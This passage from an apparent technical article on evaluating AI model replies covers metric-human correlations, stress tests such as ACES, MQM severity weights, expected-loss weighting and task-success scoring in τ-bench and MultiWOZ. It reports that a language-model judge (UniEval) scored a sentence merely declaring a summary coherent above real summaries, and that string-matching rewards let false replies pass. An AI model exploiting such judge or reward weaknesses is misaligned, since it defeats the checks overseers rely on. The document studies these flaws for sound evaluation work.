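A system's average value is its average ordinary quality minus c times its error rate. If all systems had the same error rate, errors would lower every average equally, and a metric that ignored them would still have a correlation of 1 with average value and rank the systems correctly. The ranking can be wrong only when some systems make more errors than others.

Suppose the systems' average quality has a standard deviation of 0.3 and their error rates have a standard deviation of half a percentage point, again independently. The metric's correlation with the systems' average value is then:

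1/√(1 + (0.005c/0.3)²)

This is 0.999 at c = 3, higher than the 0.96 for single replies, and 0.51 at c = 100. Averaging makes the human scores almost useless for exposing the metric's weakness, which would still lead to many wrong choices between systems.

Comparing two systems directly is no easier. If one assistant makes severe errors in 1% of replies and another in 2%, their average human scores differ by 0.03 at c = 3. With 1,000 rated replies from each, the standard error of that difference is about 0.05. Raters would have to score about 10,000 replies from each assistant for the difference to reach two standard errors. Even then, a slightly friendlier tone in the worse assistant could cancel it out. GAUGE's supervisor also had difficulty distinguishing similar agents, although it ranked agents well overall.

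Agreement on preferences has a further weakness, because it counts a metric's mistakes without showing which system they favour. In *Favi-Score*, von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues (2024) point out that a metric can disagree with people in only 10% of comparisons and still choose the wrong system, if all its mistakes favour the same one. They propose a score for this favouritism:

Favi-Score = (winning margin according to the metric − winning margin according to people) / number of disagreements

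The Favi-Score runs from −2 to 2, and 0 means that a metric's mistakes favour both assistants equally. Suppose assistants A and B each answer 1,000 questions, and A misquotes the price in 50 replies. People with the price list prefer B in those 50 cases and A in 490 of the others, so B wins by 510 to 490. A metric that matches their choices in all but those 50 cases favours A by 540 to 460. It matches people's choices 95% of the time, but its Favi-Score is 2, the maximum bias towards A, because all its mistakes favour A.

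The Favi-Score would reveal the problem with this metric only if the raters had the price list. Von Däniken and colleagues treat human ratings as correct, though they acknowledge that these ratings have their own problems. Raters without the list might prefer A in the same 50 cases, and the metric would then agree with them every time.

Metrics often disagree with people even by the usual standard. In a comparison of nine translation systems, von Däniken and colleagues found that the metric COMET-22 matched human judgments on 61.1% of pairs of systems. In *Correction of Errors in Preference Ratings from Automated Metrics for Text Generation*, Deriu, von Däniken and colleagues (2023) tested metrics for chatbots, summaries and translations and found that they agreed with human ratings on only about half of the pairs. In about 30% of pairs, the metric showed a significant difference where the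 human ratings showed none, and in 10% to 20% it gave the higher score to the system that people had rated worse. Some of the differences in the 30% may be real but too small for the human evaluation to detect, since it used 50 to 500 ratings while the metrics supplied 1,000 or more.

Deriu and colleagues also correct the metric's results with a statistical model, which uses a sample of human ratings to estimate how often the metric makes each kind of mistake. The corrected results led to the same conclusions as a full human evaluation in 95% of cases, with about half as many human ratings. But the model assumes that a metric's chance of a mistake depends only on which reply people prefer, and not on the question. A metric that doesn't detect wrong prices violates this assumption, because it makes more mistakes on questions about prices.

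### When the raters miss the errors too

If raters overlook every severe error, their scores reflect only ordinary quality. A metric that measures only ordinary quality then has a perfect correlation of 1 with those scores. A better metric, which subtracts 100 for each severe error to reflect its true harm, has a correlation of only 0.10 with the same scores.

The better metric also loses if the raters catch every error but can subtract only three standard deviations. For a metric that subtracts k and raters who subtract c, the correlation is:

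(1 + kc·p(1 − p)) / √((1 + k²p(1 − p)) × (1 + c²p(1 − p)))

With errors in 1% of replies, k = 100 and c = 3, this correlation is 0.38. The metric that ignores errors has a correlation of 0.96, so a developer who chose by correlation would pick the wrong metric.

A rank correlation, which uses only the order of the scores, would be fairer to the better metric, giving it almost 1.00 and the other about 0.98. But noise in the human ratings could easily hide such a small gap. Similarly, when Amrhein and Sennrich retrained COMET with larger penalties for wrong numbers, its correlation with human scores barely changed.

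### Stress tests

In a stress test, the tester inserts a known error into a good text and checks whether the metric's score falls, so the test does not depend on raters noticing the error. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) applied such tests to metrics for translation, summarisation and open-ended writing. They looked for a "commensurate drop", meaning that a worse error should lower the score more.

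Tests on deliberately altered texts exposed several failures that correlations with human ratings had not revealed. BERTScore did not reliably fall when a summary lost its ending, because precision rose enough to offset the drop in recall. One version of MAUVE, a metric for open-ended writing, fell by 99.4% when ten random tokens replaced the end of each text, but by only 1.3% when they replaced the beginning.

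A third metric, UniEval, scores summaries by asking a language model questions such as whether a summary is coherent. He et al. replaced each summary with a sentence that only declared the summary coherent, consistent and relevant. That sentence averaged 0.905, while the real summaries averaged 0.864.

However, a metric could pass a test with a drop of any size, not just a commensurate one. It passed if its average score was lower for the damaged texts than for the originals or, in tests with several amounts of damage, if its average score kept falling as the damage increased. Its response to harmless changes did not affect the result.

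BLEU passed every translation test under this rule. It would also pass on the toilet paper replies, even though it penalises the incorrect figure of 24 no more than the harmless variant. A useful test has to include harmless changes and compare their penalties with those for factual errors.

### Wrong numbers and names in ACES

ACES (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022) is the largest of these tests for translation metrics. It contains 36,476 examples of 68 phenomena in 146 language pairs. Each example has a source sentence, a reference, a good translation and an incorrect one. The good translation need not be perfect, only better than the incorrect one.

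ACES tests metrics on wrong numbers and names at three levels of difficulty. At the first level, the good and incorrect translations differ only in the error. At the second, the incorrect translation is a copy of the reference with one error, while the good one is worded slightly differently from the reference. At the third, the good translation is worded very differently from the reference. The toilet paper replies can illustrate all three levels, with BLEU as the metric.

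| Level | True reply | BLEU | False reply | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless variant | 0.78 | Harmless variant with 24 rolls | 0.53 |
| 2 | Harmless variant | 0.78 | Reference with 24 rolls | 0.78 |
| 3 | Correct paraphrase | 0 | Reference with 24 rolls | 0.78 |

BLEU passes only the first level, because ACES counts a tie as a failure. The usual test only swaps a number in a correct translation. Amrhein and colleagues considered this "overly simplistic", so they added the harder levels.

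The learned metrics that use a reference also did much worse on average at the higher levels, while metrics that compare the translation directly with the source declined less. In a second *ACES* paper, Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2023) found the same pattern in the following year's metrics. Reference-based metrics also did little better than chance when a false translation reused most of the reference's words, for example by swapping the years in which a speaker visited Oslo and Zurich.

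This doesn't justify evaluating an assistant without a reference. A translation metric that uses no reference can still check a number against the source sentence, but a customer's question usually doesn't contain the right number.

ACES reports its results as:

τ = (correct rankings − failures) / (correct rankings + failures)

A τ of 0 means the metric ranked half the pairs correctly. Wrong numbers and names belong to a group of about 10,000 examples that also includes dates, units and nonsense words. The average τ for this group was 0.24 in 2022 and 0.25 in 2023, or about 62% of pairs ranked correctly. In 2023, BLEU ranked 29% correctly and BERTScore 47%.

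*Machine Translation Meta Evaluation through Translation Accuracy Challenge Sets* (Moghe, Fazla and colleagues, 2025) added a measure of how heavily a metric penalizes errors. The measure is the average difference between the metric's scores for the good and incorrect translations, divided by the interquartile range of its scores for ordinary translations (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles). A penalty of 1 is therefore as large as the score gap between a fairly good ordinary translation and a fairly poor one.

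The table converts τ into percentages for some of the 2023 metrics. The first column covers the group with wrong numbers and names, and the other two cover mistranslations of all kinds.

| Metric | Numbers, names and similar: ranked correctly | All mistranslations: ranked correctly | All mistranslations: average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT-20 | 57% | 71% | 0.18 |
| xCOMET-Ensemble | 78% | 83% | 0.43 |
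| MetricX-23 | 83% | 79% | 0.41 |
| MetricX-23-QE (no reference) | 80% | 83% | 0.90 |
| GEMBA-MQM (no reference) | 65% | 58% | 1.57 |

The newer learned metrics detected these errors much better than BLEU, but xCOMET and the reference-based MetricX gave them an average penalty of less than half the interquartile range. GEMBA-MQM, which prompts GPT-4 to mark errors, had the worst detection rate for mistranslations in the table but by far the largest penalty. The low rate is probably due in part to ties, because GEMBA-MQM gives two translations the same score when it marks no errors in either. Today's language models may well do better, but detection rate and penalty size would both still be necessary, because a metric can rank last on one and first on the other.

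### Inserted errors and natural ones

Errors that a tester inserts may be easier to detect than those an assistant makes. If a tester changes one number in a long reply, the rest may contradict it. An assistant's error often comes with supporting text, as when the toilet paper company's agent confirmed the false number and apologised for unclear messaging. He et al. acknowledge that their artificial errors cover real ones poorly, and that a metric could pass all their tests and still have blind spots.

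ACES includes some real translation errors, which also show how much metric results depend on the correct text chosen for comparison. In one set, where the errors were invented words, Amrhein and colleagues corrected each error with either the word used in the reference or a synonym. The average τ of reference-based metrics was 0.32 lower with the synonym, equivalent to ranking 16 fewer pairs in every 100 correctly. The errors were the same in both cases, but the metrics scored correct translations lower when their wording differed from the reference.

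Natural errors take a lot of work to collect because they are rare. If 1% of an assistant's replies contain a severe error, someone has to check about 10,000 replies against the company's records to find 100. Inserted errors can make up most of a test set, with a smaller set of natural errors to check whether the results hold for those too.

Testers also need new examples as metrics improve. WMT, the annual machine translation conference, runs a task in which one group of researchers builds examples they expect current metrics to get wrong, and the metrics' developers then run their metrics on them. In the 2026 round, the examples could also target a separate task, detecting translations with no errors. A company with an assistant similarly needs to know which replies are safe to send without review.

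### A test for an assistant's metric

A company can test a metric on replies that it has checked against its own records. Some replies should contain severe errors, and the rest should be correct but vary in wording and other harmless ways. The company then sets a threshold so that the metric flags a fixed share of the correct replies, such as 5%, and measures recall, the share of severe errors the metric flags at that threshold. Fixing the false-alarm rate prevents a metric from scoring well by flagging nearly everything.

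BLEU fails this test on the toilet paper replies because it scores the correct paraphrase below every false reply. If the company allows no false alarms, BLEU's recall is zero.

Unlike a correlation of 0.96, the two rates also let a company estimate how many replies it would have to review and how many severe errors would still reach customers. Suppose an assistant sends 10,000 replies a week, 100 of them with a severe error, and the metric has a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The metric would flag 575 replies for review, 80 of which would contain a severe error, and miss the other 20.

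The test set needs enough errors to estimate recall reliably. If the metric catches 80 of 100 severe errors, its true recall could plausibly be from 71% to 87%. The company should also measure recall separately for prices, dates, entitlements and reports of actions, because a good overall figure can hide a weakness in one of them, as COMET's did for numbers in DEMETR.

Recall treats every severe error alike, so the company should also test whether costlier errors get larger penalties. It can take pairs of errors with different costs and count how often the metric lowers the score more for the costlier one, counting harmless changes as errors that cost nothing. BLEU fails this test too, because it gives the toilet paper reply the same 0.92 whether the new price is wrong by one cent ($69.51) or ten times too high ($695.00). To run this test, the company must first decide how much each kind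 of error costs.

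## Weighting errors by severity

Translation researchers already weight errors by severity. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), an annotator marks every error in a text and gives it a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. Each severity has a weight, and the text's score is the sum of its errors' weights. Unlike a deduction on a five-point scale, a severity weight has no upper limit. But the weights in common use are small, and researchers did not derive them from the consequences of errors.

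### The standard weights

The weights that most machine translation research now uses come from *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021).

| Severity | Error | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Segment too garbled to mark individual errors | 25 |
| Major | Any other | 5 |
| Minor | Punctuation | 0.1 |
| Minor | Any other | 1 |
| Neutral | Any | 0 |

A major error may confuse or mislead the reader, usually because it changes the meaning significantly. A minor error is noticeable but not misleading, and the neutral level is for an annotator's personal preferences. Annotators work in segments of one or more sentences and mark at most five errors in each, choosing the most severe if there are more, so a segment's score runs from 0 (perfect) to 25. According to *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025), recent evaluations use longer segments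 and no longer cap the score at 25.

Under this scheme, the reply that promises 24 rolls instead of 48 would get 5 points, the same as a reply with five awkward phrases. A reply of pure gibberish would get 25, although it would do the customer less harm because nobody would act on it. Ranking gibberish as the worse error makes sense for translation, where readers learn nothing from a garbled passage, but a company scoring its assistant would have to reverse the order.

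The MQM standard also has a "critical" level, with suggested weights of 1 for minor errors, 10 for major ones and 100 for critical ones. Freitag and colleagues dropped this level because they wanted a scheme for translation in general, and a critical error does disproportionate harm in a particular application. They also expected annotators to disagree about where "major" ends and "critical" begins. Their reasoning applies less to a company with a single assistant, which knows what customers use the replies for and can write down which errors are critical.

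To choose the weight for major errors, Freitag and colleagues fixed the weight for minor errors at 1 and tried values from 1 to 10. For each value, they used resampling to see how stable the ranking of translation systems was. They chose 5 because it gave the best balance between stable rankings and clear differences between systems, and did not consider how much a misleading sentence might harm its reader.

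Other researchers have restored the critical level but chosen its weight in much the same way. In *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024), Qian, Orăsan and colleagues studied how well translations of Chinese social media posts preserve emotion. They compared four sets of weights, with critical errors at 9, 10, 15 or 25 points, and chose the set with 10 because it gave the most stable rankings. Its rank correlation between random samples was still only 0.27, compared with about 0.05 for the others.

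### Expert marks and crowd ratings

Freitag and colleagues tested MQM on translations from WMT's 2020 competition, using 1,418 segments from English to German and 2,000 from Chinese to English. Each segment had ten translations, including three by humans into German or two by humans into English. Six professional translators per language pair marked errors, with three marking each segment. Crowd workers and a separate group of professionals also rated the translations from 0 to 6. The table shows four of the ten Chinese-to-English versions.

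| Translation | Crowd workers' rating | Professionals' rating | MQM points (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | 5.09 | 4.34 | 3.43 |
| Human B | 5.03 | 4.29 | 3.62 |
| VolcTrans (machine) | 5.04 | 4.03 | 5.03 |
| THUNLP (machine) | 5.11 | 3.98 | 5.34 |

The crowd workers rated THUNLP above both human translations, but by MQM score both human translations ranked well ahead of the best machine translation, and THUNLP ranked seventh.

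Much of the change came from the raters' expertise rather than from marking errors, since the professionals who gave a single rating also ranked both humans first. The two methods agreed less about individual segments, with a rank correlation of about 0.5.

The professionals were also fairer to unusual wording. One of the German translations was a paraphrase in which linguists had reworded an existing translation as much as possible. Crowd workers ranked it fifth, behind two machines, while both groups of professionals ranked it above every machine. MQM helps here because an annotator has to point to a specific error before taking off points, so the correct paraphrase of the toilet paper reply, which BLEU scored at 0, would lose no points.

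Ranking the systems by their major errors alone gave almost the same order as the full score, but this is weak evidence that a weight of 5 is high enough, because major errors were common in this material. They made up 47% of all errors in the Chinese-to-English translations. In the best German translation, minor errors contributed 0.54 points per segment and major ones only 0.22. A good assistant is more like that translation, because its errors are mostly slightly awkward sentences and only rarely wrong prices.

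### When the weight decides the winner

Suppose two assistants each answer 1,000 customers. System X quotes 10 wrong prices and has no other fault. System Y gets every price right but has 100 minor flaws, such as clumsy phrases. The table shows their average points per reply for different weights on a wrong price.

| Weight of a wrong price | System X | System Y | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
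| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | X |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.10 | X |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Tie |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.10 | Y |

At the standard weight of 5, the assistant that misquotes prices looks twice as good. The order reverses once a wrong price weighs more than 10. In general, if one system makes s more severe errors and the other makes m more minor ones, the two scores are equal at:

break-even weight = m/s

Checking how stable each ranking is would not help a developer choose between these weights. X leads by about 2.7 standard errors at a weight of 5, and Y leads by about 2.9 at a weight of 100, so these opposite rankings would hold up about equally well in repeated tests.

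The choice of weights can also affect a learned metric. Juraska and colleagues trained MetricX-25 partly on MQM scores in which a major error generally carries a penalty of 5 points and a minor error 1 point. A metric that reproduced those scores perfectly would still rate System X as better.

### Setting the weight by expected loss

A company can base the weight on expected loss, which is the chance that a customer acts on the error multiplied by what it then costs:

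weight = (chance of acting on the error × resulting loss) / cost of a minor blemish

Suppose one in ten customers who are given a wrong price acts on it and loses $69.50, the cost of an unneeded delivery. The expected loss per wrong price is $6.95. If a clumsy phrase costs the company 5 cents in goodwill, a wrong price should weigh 139 times as much. System X's errors would then cost $69.50 in total, compared with $5 for System Y's.

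These inputs are guesses, but the decision may not depend on their exact values. If a blemish costs 5 cents and the break-even weight is 10, Y is better when the expected loss from a wrong price is above 50 cents, which requires more than about one customer in 140 to act on it. People at a company can often agree that the rate is at least that high without agreeing on a precise weight.

Expected loss also distinguishes errors within a category, such as a price that is wrong by one cent and one that is ten times too high. When the billing record contains the correct price, a program can compute the difference and use it in the weight. Losses such as eviction are much harder to express in money.

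Severity weights have to account for losses to customers as well as to the company. If an airline's assistant wrongly denies that a bereavement refund exists, the customer loses money and the airline saves it. An airline that counted only its own refund costs might give this error a negative weight. Developers are also poorly placed to set the weights alone, because they know less about complaints, refunds and legal claims than the staff who handle them, and they have a stake in the result.

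Whoever sets the weights should do so before seeing the scores, because in the example the choice of weight determines the winner. The company should also keep the list of errors so that others can recalculate the totals with different weights. Freitag and colleagues call such a list a "platinum standard", from which evaluators can derive different scores for different uses.

### Additive weights and gates

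A gate is a pass-or-fail condition that good performance elsewhere cannot offset. For example, a company might refuse to launch any assistant that makes a severe error in more than one reply in 1,000. Under that rule, System Y would pass and System X would fail, even if its replies were well written.

Additive weights always let a system offset some serious errors by making fewer minor ones. Even at a weight of 100, System X's 10 wrong prices would count the same as 1,000 minor blemishes, so it would tie with an assistant that had one blemish in every reply. That is the right result if 1,000 blemishes do as much harm as 10 wrong prices. A gate makes more sense when the loss is hard to quantify, because nobody has to decide how many clumsy phrases are as bad as an eviction. It also suits losses that grow out of proportion to the number of errors, as when one publicised mistake forces a company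 to shut down its assistant.

Gates lose information, however, because an assistant with no severe errors and one just under the limit both pass. An assistant can also pass by declining to answer any question about prices, so a company needs to measure usefulness as well. Benchmarks for AI agents often use task completion as the gate.

Gates need large tests because severe errors are rare. An assistant that misquotes a price in 1% of replies has a 37% chance of getting through 100 test replies without making that error. To have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once, the company has to check about 300 replies. If the error rate is 0.1%, it has to check about 3,000.

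A company can combine a gate with additive weights. It first rejects any assistant that makes too many severe errors, then ranks the rest by weighted total. The weights then matter less, because the remaining assistants all make few severe errors.

### Listing errors without weighting them

Both weights and gates require a list of errors, and some evaluations stop at the list. Reiter and Thomson (2020), in *Shared Task on Evaluating Accuracy*, proposed a competition to find factual mistakes in computer-written summaries of basketball games. Entrants could submit a program, a procedure for human checkers or a combination of the two. The output had to give each mistake's position and one of six categories:

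- an incorrect number
- an incorrect name, including places and days of the week
- another incorrect word
- a context error, where the wording leads the reader to a false conclusion
- a statement that nobody can reasonably check
- any other mistake

One summary of a game between Memphis and Phoenix said that Isaiah Thomas "added 15 points" just after describing a Memphis player's score. This was a context error because it implied that Thomas, who played for Phoenix, was on the Memphis team. An assistant could similarly mislead a customer by mentioning a discount next to a product that does not qualify for it.

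The rules also defined a mistake as something untrue in the real world, even if it agreed with the data the system had received. By that standard, the toilet paper agent's answer of 24 was a mistake, even though the company's own email contained it.

Reiter and Thomson planned to report precision and recall for each category, so a good overall result could not obscure a program's failure to catch most wrong numbers. They did not ask for severity ratings, so in the basketball example, the wrong day of the week would count as much as the false claim that Memphis had outscored Phoenix in the first half. A company could use the same kind of list and add its own weights later.

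Careful checking is slow. Reiter and Thomson report that an experienced annotator can need 30 minutes for a 300-word summary, although the systems they studied made about 20 errors per text. A short reply about a subscription should take much less time to check if the annotator has the billing record.

Moramarco and colleagues (2022) had clinicians list the errors in computer-written consultation notes and mark the critical ones. This method records every error but also gives a separate count of critical errors, which an evaluator could use as a pass/fail criterion.

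### Disagreement over severity

Annotators often disagree about how serious an error is, or whether it is an error at all. In Freitag and colleagues' study, the strictest Chinese-to-English annotator gave an average of 6.27 error points per segment and the most lenient gave 3.50. Some of this gap may come from the documents they received, although each marked a similar number of segments from every system. Strictness has little effect on the ranking when each annotator marks all the systems, as in this study. It matters more when an assistant must stay under a fixed limit to pass, because a lenient annotator may pass an assistant that a strict one would reject.

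Agreement on individual errors is also modest. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026), pairs of human annotators had an F1 of 0.45 for major errors and 0.33 for minor ones on a set of translations from 2023. Two annotators' marks counted as a match if they overlapped by at least one character and had the same severity.

Disagreement about severity can cancel out a carefully chosen weight. Suppose a company sets a 15-point penalty for a wrong price, but its annotators label half of the wrong prices minor and deduct only 1 point for each. The average penalty is then 8 points, below the break-even weight of 10, so System X wins again.

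Clearer rules can reduce this problem. A company can instruct annotators to mark as severe any price, date, entitlement or report of an action that contradicts its records, instead of asking them how misleading a reply feels. Annotators would still have to judge unusual cases, but they would not have to decide whether saying 24 instead of 48 is serious.

Annotators also miss errors. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2026) had annotators review and edit marks made earlier by themselves, another person or an automatic system. The second pass improved the annotations, mostly by finding errors that the first had missed. Severity weights have no effect on errors that nobody marks, so a second check may help more than a finer severity scale.

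### Finding the errors automatically

WMT's 2025 competition tested how well programs can mark the start and end of each error in a translation and label it major or minor. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared the programs' marks with human marks character by character. A correctly located error with the wrong severity earned half credit, so a program could call a wrong price minor and still score points.

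The three teams' main entries averaged F1 scores of 9.1%, 11.6% and 13.5% over 16 language pairs. The published average for a second human annotator is 47.5%, but this appears to be a miscalculation. Only 14 of the pairs had a second annotator, and the average score on those pairs is 40.0%. Counting the two missing pairs as 100% produces the published figure. On the same 14 pairs, the best entry averaged 13.0%, so the second annotator still scored about three times as high.

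Scores differ widely between languages, which the average does not show. The second annotator scored 93% on English to Maasai, where annotators often marked whole segments as wrong and so easily agreed on the location. The second annotator scored only 12% on English to Japanese, close to one entry's 10%. A low score can therefore reflect disagreement between people as well as a program's failure.

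In *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza (2026) point out that the formula also gives long errors more weight than short ones, although human annotators assign severity without regard to length. Suppose a reply contains a wrong "24" and an awkward phrase of 38 characters. A program that finds only the phrase has a recall of 95%, while one that finds only the wrong number has a recall of 5%. Perrella and colleagues instead calculate the overlap for each error separately and average the results, which would give both programs 50%.

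For example, Juraska and colleagues trained Google's entry, which had the best average F1, to quote the surrounding words when an error's text appeared more than once, as "48" does in the correct toilet paper reply. Such repeated strings made up 22% of the errors in their entry but only 5% of the characters. On English-to-German data from 2024, the added context raised F1 by 0.08 points. A developer who looked only at that score would see little reason to locate short errors correctly.

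The method of averaging also affects how programs rank. One program came last of 13 on Perrella and colleagues' own measure when they pooled all the errors, and first when they averaged the scores of individual translations. Many translations contain no errors, and a program that marks nothing gets a perfect score on each of those. If 99% of an assistant's replies are correct, a checker that never flags anything would average 99%.

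Results from 2026 are somewhat better but still well below human agreement. Almaghout and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and three open models on most of the WMT25 data, using a different version of the character-based score. The models reached an F1 of 0.16 to 0.18, compared with 0.43 between human annotators. None of the four was among the strongest models available by then, so newer ones may do better.

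The models came closer to the level of agreement between people on major errors than on minor ones. On the 2023 translations, Gemini's F1 was 0.43 for major errors, against 0.45 between people, and 0.17 for minor errors, against 0.33. The models may have seen the 2023 data in training, but the pattern is encouraging for a company that mainly wants to catch severe errors.

Models that score outputs can also fail to apply an explicit rule about severity. About 60% of the WMT25 translations into Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic instead. The instructions said to give a translation in the wrong language variety a score of zero, and the human annotators did so. The models gave these translations high scores because the translations were otherwise accurate. A company that tells a model to treat every wrong date as critical should check that the model applies the rule.

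WMT's new task for 2026 is to detect translations with no errors. A segment that passes should be fit to publish without human review. One entry, described in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026), prompts GPT-4.1 mini to look for errors and rate each from 1 to 4. The segment passes only if no error remains. FACET's quality score uses the same ratings as weights, so four slight changes of wording count as much as one serious distortion of meaning. When Kim and colleagues described FACET, they had no human judgments to test it against.

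WMT scores the task by the Matthews correlation coefficient. If TP is the number of clean segments passed, TN the number of faulty ones stopped, FP the number of faulty ones passed and FN the number of clean ones stopped, then:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Swapping the numbers of false positives and false negatives doesn't change the result, so passing a faulty segment counts the same as stopping a clean one. When an assistant's output is being checked, the first mistake may mean a customer gets a wrong price, while the second takes up a few minutes of a reviewer's time. A company using this kind of gate would have to weight the two mistakes separately.

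## Measuring task success

A measure of task success uses the system's records or a list of correct answers, rather than anyone's impression, to check whether the user reached their goal. A polite, fluent assistant can still fail if it didn't change an order as the user asked. False statements are harder to catch this way because many of these measures cover only the assistant's actions, or whether it mentioned the right kind of fact, without checking that the fact was correct.

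### A key of correct values

*PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997), one of the oldest measures, would detect the false 24. It evaluates spoken systems, such as a telephone service for train times. For each task, the tester writes a key listing the facts the caller and the system have to exchange, with the correct value of each. In one example, the departure city is Torino, the arrival city is Milano, the time of day is evening and the train leaves at 8 pm. After the call, the tester compares the values exchanged with the key.

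The score is kappa, which corrects the share of matching values for chance:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the share of values that match and P(E) is the share expected to match by chance. In a worked example with invented data, one system gets 79.5% of values right when chance would give 7.9%, so its kappa is 0.777.

A key for the toilet paper query would have four entries: the old quantity, the old price, the new quantity and the new price. The wrong reply contains the number 48 but still fails on the new quantity, because the key ties each value to a particular fact. Kappa pools all the facts and weights them equally, which dilutes the error. If an assistant answers 1,000 such queries and its only errors are 10 wrong new quantities, 99.75% of its values still match the key.

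PARADISE also subtracts costs, such as the number of turns or of repeated questions:

performance = α × N(κ) − Σ wᵢ × N(cᵢ)

Here cᵢ is a cost, and N rescales each measure to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A regression chooses the weights α and wᵢ that best predict user satisfaction. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) notes that only task success and the number of repetitions had a significant effect in the worked example. With real customers, the weight on task success depends on whether they know they were misinformed. In the GAUGE study's 150 rated conversations, a satisfied rating did not indicate whether the task had succeeded, so a regression on those conversations would probably give task success a weight near zero.

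### Slot error rate

Another early measure counts mistakes in the facts, or slots, that a reply should convey. *Semantically Conditioned LSTM-based Natural Language Generation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2015) defines the slot error rate as:

ERR = (p + q) / N

The slot error rate is the number of missing and redundant slots in a reply divided by the number of slots it should contain. A program counts the placeholders that stand in for slot values, so it does not check the values. The method also cannot handle yes-or-no facts, which have no value for a placeholder to replace, so it would miss a false claim that a ticket is refundable.

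A later version, in *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019), does include wrong values:

SER = (missing + added + wrong values + repetitions) / slots

The wrong reply has one wrong value in four slots, so its error rate is 0.25. A true reply that leaves out the old price also scores 0.25, and so does one that mentions the new price twice. Reporting each kind of mistake separately distinguishes these replies, and *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation* (2019) does so for missing, added and wrong values. In a manual check, its counting script matched 99.93% of slots correctly. But the checked outputs contained no wrong values, so this result is little evidence of how well the script would detect one.

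### Inform and Success on MultiWOZ

Nekvinda and Dušek describe two measures of task success that researchers report on the MultiWOZ benchmark, the Inform rate and the Success rate. A conversation counts towards the Inform rate if the last venue or train the system offered meets the user's requirements. It counts towards the Success rate if the system also mentioned every detail the user asked for, such as a phone number or postcode. If the user wants both a hotel and a train, the conversation counts only if the system provides both.

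The evaluation uses placeholders, so a system that writes "the phone number is PHONE" gets credit for the phone number even if the customer sees the wrong digits. The toilet paper reply would also succeed, since "COUNT rolls at PRICE" has placeholders for a quantity and a price.

The original program determines which venue was offered by searching the database with the system's own record of what the user wants. If the search returns several venues, the program picks one at random, so the same reply can pass on one run and fail on another.

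Bookings are harder to check. The database has no information about availability because the crowd workers who wrote the conversations were sometimes told to refuse a booking. Some evaluations copy the outcome from the original conversation, and others let the system answer at random. Neither method can establish that a sentence like "I booked the train" is true.

Putting the real values back would help only partly. Ferro and Lopez de Lacalle (2026) object in *Learning to Reason and Use Tools through Unsupervised Fine-Tuning* that string matching can accept a correct value attached to the wrong product. They instead checked answers about items in simulated shops by hand, 100 for each kind of shop. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters and the details of every item in its prompt answered 77% correctly in furniture shops, which had about nine items each, and 50% in clothes shops, which had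 about 30. More items give a model more values to mix up, but that may not explain the whole gap.

### How τ-bench scores a conversation

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is the predecessor of τ²-bench, the benchmark used in GAUGE, and also has agents serve simulated customers. The designers wrote the customers' instructions so that only one final state of the database is correct. There are 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, each with a reward of 1 or 0:

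r = r_action × r_output

The score is the product of two factors. The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the goal database, and the second is 1 if the agent's messages contain every required string of characters. Each is otherwise 0, so failing either check makes the whole score 0.

In one task, a customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The goal database shows the bottle as returned, and the agent's messages must include "54.04" and "41.64". The string check doesn't test whether the agent matches each amount to the right option.

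The toilet paper query changes no record, so every reply passes the database check. The result depends entirely on the required strings. The table shows two choices of these strings.

| Reply | True? | Requires "48" and "69.50" | Requires "48 rolls at $69.50" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Yes | Pass | Pass |
| Correct paraphrase | Yes | Pass | Fail |
| Wrong reply (24 rolls) | No | Pass | Fail |
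| Prices swapped | No | Pass | Pass |
| New price $695.00 | No | Fail | Fail |

The wrong reply passes the first check because it gives 48 as the old quantity. A new price of $169.50 would also pass that check, since it contains "69.50". Checking for the longer string rejects the wrong reply, but it also rejects the paraphrase and still accepts the swapped prices.

A better task would have the customer act on the answer. Suppose the simulated customer has instructions to cancel if the price per roll rises by more than 10% and to keep the subscription otherwise. The true rise is about 5%, so the goal database shows an active subscription. If the customer believes the agent's wrong reply, they cancel and the agent fails the task. This failure comes close to the definition of a consequential error. However, a tester needs a separate task for each decision that a false statement could affect,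 and a simulated customer that can do the arithmetic.

Yao and colleagues also measure reliability. If an agent succeeds in c of n trials of a task, the estimated chance that k trials all succeed, averaged over tasks, is:

pass^k = average of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from c. A task with three successes in four trials adds 0.75 to the average for pass^1 but nothing for pass^4. In 2024, an agent built on GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of retail tasks in a single trial, but only about 25% in all eight trials. This inconsistency matters for an assistant that answers the same question thousands of times. But repeating trials doesn't reveal errors the reward can't detect, so an agent that gave the wrong toilet paper reply in all eight trials would have a perfect score.

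### Passing without doing the task

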